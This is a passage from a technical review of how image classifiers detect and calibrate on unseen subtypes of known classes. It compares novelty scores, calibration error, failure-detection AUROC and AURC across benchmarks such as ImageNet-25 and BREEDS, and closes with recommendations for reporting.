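An AUROC of 0.72 overstates how useful the score is in practice, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the images from seen subtypes. At a threshold that flags 5% of those images, the softmax score caught 12% to 16% of images from unseen subtypes on ImageNet-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, and 6% on iNaturalist-25. With 1,000 images of each kind, that means 50 false alarms and 120 to 160 unseen images caught on the first three datasets. On iNaturalist-25, the system would catch 60, only 10 more than if it flagged 5% of images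 at random.

Most alarms would be false if unseen subtypes were less common. With 900 images of seen subtypes and 100 of unseen ones, the same threshold would flag 45 images of seen subtypes and 12 to 16 of unseen ones.

A stricter threshold catches more unseen images. On ImageNet-25, flagging every prediction with a confidence below about 93% would catch about 500 of 1,000 unseen images, but it would also raise 200 false alarms. The other 500 would include the most harmful mistakes, because a detector that flags only low-confidence predictions misses images on which the network is confidently wrong.

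### Novelty or just mistakes?

The softmax score could distinguish unseen subtypes from seen ones with an AUROC well above 0.5 without responding to novelty, because the network makes more mistakes on unseen subtypes and tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On ImageNet-25, the network misclassifies 9.0% of images from seen subtypes and 39.3% from unseen ones. With those error rates, a score that perfectly separated wrong answers from right ones, but carried no other information, would have an AUROC of 0.65 for detecting unseen subtypes.

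Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only correctly classified images. The AUROCs fell by at most 0.04, and they conclude that the scores respond to novelty. The check rules out mistakes as the main explanation, but the remaining images may still differ in difficulty. A classifier can be correct by only a narrow margin, and this may happen more often on unseen subtypes.

The selection also changes the mix of supertypes, which probably has the opposite effect. The network does far better on new dogs than on new big cats, so dogs heavily outnumber big cats among the unseen images that remain. If the network is also more confident on dogs, their larger share makes the unseen images look more familiar and lowers the AUROC.

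### Why feature distance fails

The Mahalanobis distance ranks unseen subtypes as slightly *less* novel than seen ones. Su and colleagues suggest that training on broad labels merges the subtypes within each supertype, so a new breed ends up among the familiar ones. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe a more general version of this problem, in which classifiers discard information irrelevant to their task even though it might reveal that an image is unusual.

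If this account is right, training on separate breeds should make new breeds easier to detect. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) compared two networks, one trained on separate breeds and the other on 100 classes, with all breeds merged into a single "dog" class. When the network was trained on separate breeds, most detectors had an AUROC above 0.70 on unseen breeds. The merged network could still detect objects that weren't dogs, with AUROCs approaching 0.80.

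Pretraining on 1,000 separate ImageNet classes also raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on ImageNet-25 from 0.45 to 0.75, which is consistent with the same explanation. Su and colleagues trained networks from scratch to name the seen subtypes in the BREEDS tasks. Those networks would allow a cleaner test, but Su and colleagues report no detection scores for them.

Even with detailed labels, however, new subtypes can be hard to detect. Lang and colleagues' networks were trained on separate bird species and still had trouble detecting new species with close relatives in the training data. *Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) held out categories of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, and found that existing detectors had particular trouble with such fine distinctions.

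Merging alone would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but not one consistently below it. Su and colleagues treat the result as chance level, but on ImageNet-25 the AUROC is 0.047 below chance, and the margin of error from the choice of test images is only about 0.01 if the images are independent. They do not specify whether each centre represents a supertype or a subtype. If a single centre represents all dogs, it could be far from many familiar breeds, and distance would then be a poor measure of novelty even if the features kept the breeds apart.

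### Using a novelty score to set the temperature

A system can score novelty on a continuous scale instead of using a hard threshold. Li and Hoiem, who gave each image its own temperature, took novelty scores from ODIN, an existing detector. They rescaled the scores so that the 5th percentile on the training images became 0 and the 95th became 1, then clipped scores outside that range to 0 or 1.

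The best weight for novelty was usually zero, probably because the validation images with high novelty scores were unusual pictures of familiar subtypes. Raising the temperature for those images improves the fit only if the network is more overconfident on them than on other familiar images. The network's error rate on new breeds has no effect on the search for the best weight.

The method showed no clear benefit on the cat and dog task, where the weight was not always zero. Its ECE on unseen breeds was 5.7 points, compared with 6.0 for ordinary temperature scaling, but its error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence was 2.4%, compared with 2.2%. When the tuning data included unfamiliar faces, though, the method did better than even the ensemble of ten networks tuned on the same mix, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.297 compared with 0.313.

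### Is novelty the right thing to detect?

The network classifies many images of unseen subtypes correctly, so those images don't need review. Suppose a perfect detector sent every unseen image to a person, in a set of 1,000 unseen and 1,000 seen images from ImageNet-25. The network would have classified 607 of the unseen images correctly, and its 90 mistakes on seen images would go unreviewed. The reviewer would catch 81% of all the mistakes by checking half of the images. That is better than the 50% expected from checking a random half, but most of the reviews would be unnecessary. For dogs, the network would have misclassified only 4 of every 100 flagged images.

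Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz similarly object that reject-or-classify ignores how certain the classifier is, so it can reject images that are easy to classify. Their alternative gives the most unusual 5% of validation images an extra label, roughly "none of these", and learns how to weigh the novelty score against the logits. The extra label makes sense for a screwdriver shown to a classifier of cows and camels, but it would be wrong for a Dalmatian, because "dog" is still the right answer.

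*Failure detection* is a more direct way to catch mistakes, since it looks for wrong answers whatever their cause. Detecting novelty is more useful for collecting pictures of new subtypes for training, or for a biologist looking for undescribed species. It could also help set the right temperature, since confidence should depend on how often the network is right on similar images. But even a perfect novelty detector would group new dogs with new big cats, and the two need very different corrections.

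### Detectors for new classes

Most research on novelty detection concerns classes for which the classifier has no correct label. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set of 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K, and checked them by hand to remove familiar objects. They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The newer detectors were only slightly better than maximum softmax probability at finding new classes, so there is little reason to expect that a newer score would have substantially improved the results of Su and colleagues.

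Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky's main finding was that detectors are more sensitive to changes in appearance than to changes in meaning, such as new classes. Among images equally far from the ImageNet-1K images by a separate measure of visual similarity, the newer detectors picked out artistic renditions of familiar classes more easily than new classes. Su and colleagues credit this work to the wrong authors and report the opposite, that detectors respond mainly to changes in meaning. Their own results fit the original finding better, since their network's confidence fell further on corrupted images than on unseen subtypes.

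*ImageNet-OOD* does not test subtype shift, because it deliberately excludes ambiguous cases. It leaves out subtypes of the ImageNet-1K classes, all organisms, and classes that fit a broader reading of the training labels. For example, a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat is new.

### Detectors that use a hierarchy

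Other detectors are designed to recognise both that a dog is a dog and that its breed is new. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Linderman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a classifier that gives broader answers as images become more ambiguous, so it can label a bird of an unknown species "bird" instead of rejecting the picture.

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, train a separate network for each level of the hierarchy. With dogs and cats, one network learns the two broad labels and another learns the breeds. The probability of a new kind of cat is then

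$$p(\text{new cat}) = p(\text{cat}) \times p(\text{new} \mid \text{cat})$$

The broad network supplies the first factor. The second comes from the breed network and is high when that network spreads its probability over several cat breeds or outside cats altogether. With $P$ as the total probability of the known cat breeds, and $H$ as the entropy among them (a measure of how evenly that probability is spread), the method sets

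$$p(\text{new} \mid \text{cat}) = \frac{H + 1 - P}{(H + 1 - P) + P} = \frac{H + 1 - P}{H + 1}$$

Suppose there are two known cat breeds. If the breed network gives each 30%, $H$ is 0.69 and the probability that the cat is a new breed is 65%. If it gives them 95% and 3%, that probability is only 14%.

The table shows the results in percentages. A prediction for a new class is fully correct only if it names the right broad category without choosing a known subtype.

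| Dataset | Right broad category for new classes (broad-label network / fine-label network) | New classes placed fully correctly | Known classes named correctly (fine-label network alone → ProHOC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 70.1 / 68.5 | 30.3 | 79.7 → 62.5 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 76.5 / 73.6 | 35.6 | 72.4 → 57.7 |
| Aircraft | 67.3 / 50.3 | 22.7 | 84.7 → 78.0 |

The networks trained on broad labels were better than those trained on fine labels at naming the broad category of new classes, by 17 points on aircraft. Fine labels may still make novelty easier to detect, which is a good reason to train both kinds of network. ProHOC placed more new classes correctly than the method of Linderman and colleagues, which placed 8% to 14% correctly, but ProHOC still misplaced at least about two thirds. It also named fewer known classes correctly, because it stopped at a broad category too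 often.

ProHOC, unlike *ImageNet-OOD*, addresses unseen subtypes of known supertypes. But its main measures are accuracy and the distance between the predicted and correct places in the hierarchy, which don't show whether its confidence in a supertype such as "dog" is well calibrated.

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, come closer to measuring that. They plotted accuracy against confidence for a ProHOC model on iNaturalist 2019. When the model predicted a new class within a broad category, its confidence in that exact prediction had no relation to its accuracy. They also summed the probabilities of the broad category and everything below it, which gives the confidence that the image belongs to that category, whether its subtype is known or new. Predictions with a high total were highly accurate. This is encouraging for confidence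 in supertypes, but the plot groups images by the model's prediction, so it mixes new classes with known ones that the model mistook for new.

Their new method also trains on unlabelled images that include the unknown classes. As training continued, the model became overconfident and assigned these images to categories that were too specific. Correct assignments tended to come early, so the researchers blocked the late ones, which largely prevented the problem. However, the test uses the same unknown classes as the unlabelled training images, so the results do not show how the method would handle a subtype absent from training altogether.

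## What does accuracy alone hide?

Accuracy on unseen subtypes does not show how overconfident a network is, or whether its confidence still helps identify its mistakes. The table lists the five networks that Su and colleagues trained on Nonliving-26, starting with the one that lost the least accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | ECE on unseen subtypes | Calibration gap |
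|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 32.9 | 30.3% | 45.8 | 24.5 |
| AlexNet | 35.9 | 39.8% | 24.6 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.6 | 46.5% | 28.1 | 22.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 38.0 | 42.9% | 33.7 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 45.3% | 26.5 | 22.1 |

The vision transformer lost the least accuracy, but it has the second-largest calibration gap and by far the highest calibration error on unseen subtypes. Its loss is small partly because its accuracy on seen subtypes was only 63.2%. Ranking the networks by accuracy on unseen subtypes avoids this problem, but it puts AlexNet fourth even though it has the lowest calibration error.

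With 2,600 test images in each set, chance could explain the 3-point difference in accuracy loss between the transformer and AlexNet, but not the 21-point difference in ECE. But each row comes from a single training run, so the table doesn't show which architecture to choose.

A large gain in accuracy can also leave calibration error almost unchanged. Jaeger and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, using the BREEDS task Entity-13. On unseen subtypes, the transformer was right 75.9% of the time and the ResNet-50 63.6%, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 21 and 22 points. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, mean confidence was about 97% for the transformer and 86% for the ResNet-50. From seen to unseen subtypes, the transformer's accuracy fell by 22 points and its confidence by only about 3, while the ResNet-50's accuracy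 fell by 29 points and its confidence by about 10.

This complicates the earlier evidence that pretraining makes confidence follow accuracy more closely. That evidence came from one ResNet-50 with frozen layers, whereas here the researchers fine-tuned a transformer, and its confidence followed accuracy less closely. The transformer's lead in accuracy may also come partly from its pretraining, since Entity-13 takes its "unseen" subtypes from ImageNet.

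### Does confidence still rank right answers above wrong ones?

A network can be overconfident on average and still be less confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones. To measure this, Su and colleagues used the failure-detection AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one from the same set. ResNet-50's confidence still separated correct predictions from wrong ones on unseen subtypes, but less well than on seen subtypes. The AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.783 in ImageNet-25 and from 0.895 to 0.846 in iNaturalist-25.

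Rescaling the confidences cannot undo this loss. Suppose a correction replaces every confidence $c$ with $h(c)$, where $h$ is strictly increasing. Then

$$h(c_1) > h(c_2) \iff c_1 > c_2$$

so every pair of predictions keeps its order, and the AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling is such a correction, apart from the occasional swaps that can occur with more than two supertypes.

A correction that varies from picture to picture could change the confidence ranking. If a detector gave only unseen subtypes a higher temperature, those pictures would rank lower in a mixed set, behind familiar pictures that the network is more likely to get right. Novelty scores so far are weak, which limits how well this could work.

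### What a worse ranking costs

The ranking matters for a system that answers when its confidence is high and passes the other pictures to a person. Its *coverage* is the share of pictures it answers, and its *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) explains that passing on more pictures lowers the risk but also the coverage.

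Take five pictures in order of falling confidence, and suppose the network gets the third and the fifth wrong.

| Pictures answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is roughly the average of the last column, which is 0.197 here. A lower AURC is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as the expected risk when someone picks the coverage at random.

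The AURC can also be written as an average over mistakes, each with its own weight, as *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows:

$$\text{AURC} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(1 - G)\cdot \text{error}\bigr]$$

Here error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $G$ is the share of pictures with lower confidence. A mistake in the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69. A mistake ranked above 99% of pictures has a weight of 4.6, because it stays among the accepted answers until the system rejects almost everything.

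Su and colleagues report that the AURC in ImageNet-25 rose 18-fold, from 0.011 on seen subtypes to 0.196 on unseen ones. Much of that increase comes from the higher error rate rather than worse ranking. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that if a system ranks pictures at random, its risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so random ranking would give an AURC of about 0.09 on seen subtypes and 0.39 on unseen ones. Ranking by confidence gave an AURC about 88% lower than random ranking on seen subtypes and 50% lower on unseen ones.

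Even a perfect ranking leaves some risk, because the system has to accept wrong answers once it runs out of right ones. With an error rate of $r$, the lowest possible AURC is

$$\text{AURC}^* = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

which is 0.004 on seen subtypes and 0.090 on unseen ones. A perfect ranking would thus have shown a 21-fold increase, so an 18-fold increase is no evidence by itself that the ranking got worse. A fairer measure is how much of the *avoidable* risk the ranking removes, meaning the difference between random and perfect ranking. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the reported AURCs and error rates. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 elsewhere, with seen subtypes first.

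| Benchmark | Failure-detection AUROC | Error rate | AURC | Avoidable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 → 0.733 | 15.3% → 55.2% | 0.031 → 0.363 | 87% → 53% |
| ImageNet-25 | 0.931 → 0.783 | 9.0% → 39.3% | 0.011 → 0.196 | 92% → 65% |
| Living-17 | 0.928 → 0.748 | 10.8% → 43.2% | 0.014 → 0.248 | 92% → 57% |
| Nonliving-26 | 0.917 → 0.757 | 16.0% → 54.7% | 0.028 → 0.331 | 90% → 60% |
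| iNaturalist-25 | 0.895 → 0.846 | 23.8% → 36.4% | 0.058 → 0.136 | 87% → 79% |

The ranking got worse on all five benchmarks. On ImageNet-25, if the ranking had still removed 92% of the avoidable risk on unseen subtypes, the AURC would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.196. So a little over half of the rise in AURC comes from extra mistakes and the rest from worse ranking. This split is rough because, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out, subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking doesn't fully remove the influence of accuracy. The AUROC, which compares only right answers with wrong ones, also fell on every benchmark.

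Classifiers have similar accuracy and ECE on the unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25 and iNaturalist-25, but their confidence predicts mistakes much better on iNaturalist-25. A person who checked the least confident answers would therefore find more of the errors there than on ImageNet-25.

Confidence may rank answers worse on ImageNet-25 partly because classifiers fail almost completely on some supertypes. New big cats alone account for nearly a tenth of the ResNet-50's mistakes on unseen subtypes, and its confidence in those answers is high enough that many rank above correct answers about other things. Su and colleagues do not report AUROC within each supertype, so it is unclear whether confidence also ranks answers badly among, say, new birds alone.

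The AURC also compares seen and unseen subtypes at equal coverage, while a deployed system usually keeps a fixed confidence threshold. Fewer predictions on unseen subtypes would pass that threshold, which gives some protection the AURC doesn't measure. The amount of protection depends on the error rate among the accepted pictures, which Su and colleagues don't report.

### Why measure accuracy and ranking together?

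Jaeger and colleagues argued for the AURC before Su and colleagues adopted it. Jaeger and colleagues objected to the failure-detection AUROC because each network makes its own set of mistakes, so a change in training that adds easily detected mistakes can raise the score.

For example, the five pictures above have an AUROC of 0.83, because the right answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in five of the six pairs of right and wrong answers. Suppose a different training method makes the network get the fourth picture wrong too. All the right answers now rank above all the wrong ones, so the AUROC rises to 1. But the network makes three mistakes instead of two, and the AURC worsens from 0.197 to 0.287.

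On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout (0.889 against 0.875) but lower accuracy (73.3% against 75.5%) and a worse AURC (0.073 against 0.067, where lower is better). ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate whether an answer is right. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

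The two measures agree more closely when accuracy is equal. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, if two models have the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve at every point if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve at every point. Accuracy differs greatly between seen and unseen subtypes, so this result doesn't apply and a test of subtype shift needs both measures.

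### How different scores handle subclass shift

Jaeger and colleagues also tested several confidence scores under what they call subclass shift. Only two of their four tests use unseen subtypes in the sense of BREEDS. One is Entity-13, and the other is CIFAR-100 with one random class held out of each supertype. They dropped "vehicles 2" from CIFAR-100 because it overlaps with "vehicles 1". The other two change where the pictures come from. iWildCam has wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and Camelyon has tissue slides from a new hospital.

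The table shows the AURC on the shifted pictures for convolutional networks.

| Confidence score | Entity-13 | CIFAR-100 | iWildCam | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.175 | 0.230 | 0.070 | 0.143 |
| The same, averaged over dropout runs | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.066 | 0.151 |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 0.174 | 0.234 | 0.070 | 0.143 |
| Highest logit | 0.188 | 0.233 | 0.088 | 0.143 |
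| ConfidNet | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.144 | 0.132 |
| Deep Gamblers (a learned option to abstain) | 0.185 | 0.376 | 0.089 | 0.218 |

No score consistently beat ordinary softmax confidence. ConfidNet did better on Camelyon but had twice the AURC on iWildCam. On Entity-13, where the results average only two training runs, the scores hardly differed. A developer is therefore unlikely to gain much on unseen subtypes by replacing the confidence score without changing the network.

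The Entity-13 results closely match those of Su and colleagues on ImageNet-25. With softmax confidence, the ResNet-50's AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.780, and the share of avoidable risk it removed, calculated as above, fell from 92% to 66%. Its ECE rose from 3 to 22 points. The test included more than 167,000 pictures of unseen subtypes, so this is good independent evidence that both calibration and ranking get worse.

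The pretrained transformer was no better at ranking its answers, with an AUROC of 0.782 on unseen subtypes. Its AURC was lower, at 0.105, because it made fewer mistakes. Distance in its feature space was even less reliable, with an AUROC of 0.634.

Changes other than unseen subtypes can also damage the ranking. Camelyon had no new subtypes, but its AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.712 as accuracy fell by 20 points. On iWildCam, accuracy fell by only 3 points and the AUROC rose slightly. An average over all four tests would hide these differences.

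Synthetic corruption seems to harm failure detection less than unseen subtypes do. With dropout averaging, corruption of CIFAR-100 pictures lowered accuracy by 27 points and the AUROC by 0.054. On Entity-13, unseen subtypes lowered accuracy by 29 points and the AUROC by 0.161. This fits the finding that confidence reacts more strongly to corruption, but the two tests use different networks and pictures, and the corruption result averages mild and severe damage. Measuring failure detection under the matched corruptions of Su and colleagues would give a better comparison, but they did not do this.

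### A calibrated classifier can still be useless

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores either. Suppose the ResNet-50 kept all its answers on the unseen subtypes of ImageNet-25 but gave each one a confidence of 60.7%, its average accuracy there. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help to find mistakes, and its AURC would double from 0.196 to 0.393. The original, overconfident network is much more useful for deciding which pictures to check.

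The reverse is also possible. If the network gave every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong answer 98%, its AUROC would be 1, but its ECE would be about 38 points.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore treat calibration and ranking as separate aims. They argue that a system which only accepts or rejects answers doesn't need calibrated confidences, because the developer can use validation pictures to choose a threshold, such as the one that accepts the most pictures while keeping the error rate below 15%.

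That argument depends on the validation pictures resembling the ones the system will classify. Jaeger and colleagues tried such a threshold with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. It kept errors close to the 15% target on ordinary test pictures, but the guarantee began to fail on corrupted ones. Li and Hoiem's error rates among answers with at least 99% confidence show that unseen subtypes can also make a threshold fail.

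Calibration matters more when someone uses the network's confidence to make decisions. Suppose a mistake costs five times as much as having a person check an answer. The cheapest policy is then to check every answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If a network gives 84% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time, someone relying on that confidence would leave them unchecked, even though checking them would cost half as much as the expected mistakes.

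### When one measure improves and another gets worse

Measures of worst-case performance can also conflict. Researchers in this field usually report *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower *worst-case precision*. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share for any label.

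In an invented example, a test set has 900 dogs and 100 bears. One network recognises 50 of the bears and calls 10 dogs "bear". Another, trained to give bears more weight, recognises 80 bears but calls 80 dogs "bear". Accuracy on bears rises from 50% to 80%, but the share of "bear" answers that are right falls from 83% to 50%. A user who sees only the answers may prefer the first network.

Yang and colleagues also point out that worst-group accuracy does not reflect calibration error. They conclude that existing methods have made no progress on groups absent from training. On Living-17, however, the best worst-group accuracy they list is 33.1%, up from 27.7% with ordinary training. Even that method misclassified about two thirds of the pictures in its worst group.

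### What should a subtype test report?

The conflicts above suggest the following measurements:

1. Accuracy and mean confidence on seen and unseen subtypes, not only the gaps between them. The transformer on Nonliving-26 had the smallest accuracy loss and the lowest accuracy.
2. ECE on both sets, before and after recalibration on seen subtypes, because mean confidence alone can hide errors that cancel out.
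3. Failure-detection AUROC, and the AURC next to the error rate. Without the error rate, readers cannot tell a worse ranking from a larger number of mistakes.
4. Coverage and error rate at a threshold chosen on seen subtypes. This shows what would happen if a developer deployed the system without knowing about the new subtypes. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports coverage for several target error rates and checks whether the actual errors stay within each target.
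5. The same results for a stated mix of seen and unseen subtypes. A real system ranks both kinds of picture together, and separate AURCs do not determine the AURC of the mix.
6. Results for each supertype, grouped once by the true label and once by the network's answer. The first grouping shows which animals or objects the network fails to recognise, and the second shows which answers users should distrust.
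7. The spread over several training runs and several choices of unseen subtypes. Researchers should calculate the AURC for each run before averaging. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling predictions made with different temperatures can give an appreciably different AURC.
8. The numerical precision of the confidences. A computer may round very high confidences to exactly 1, which erases their order. On the seen subtypes of Entity-13, the AUROC of Jaeger and colleagues' transformer was 0.944 with 64-bit numbers, 0.889 with the usual 32 bits and 0.727 with 16.
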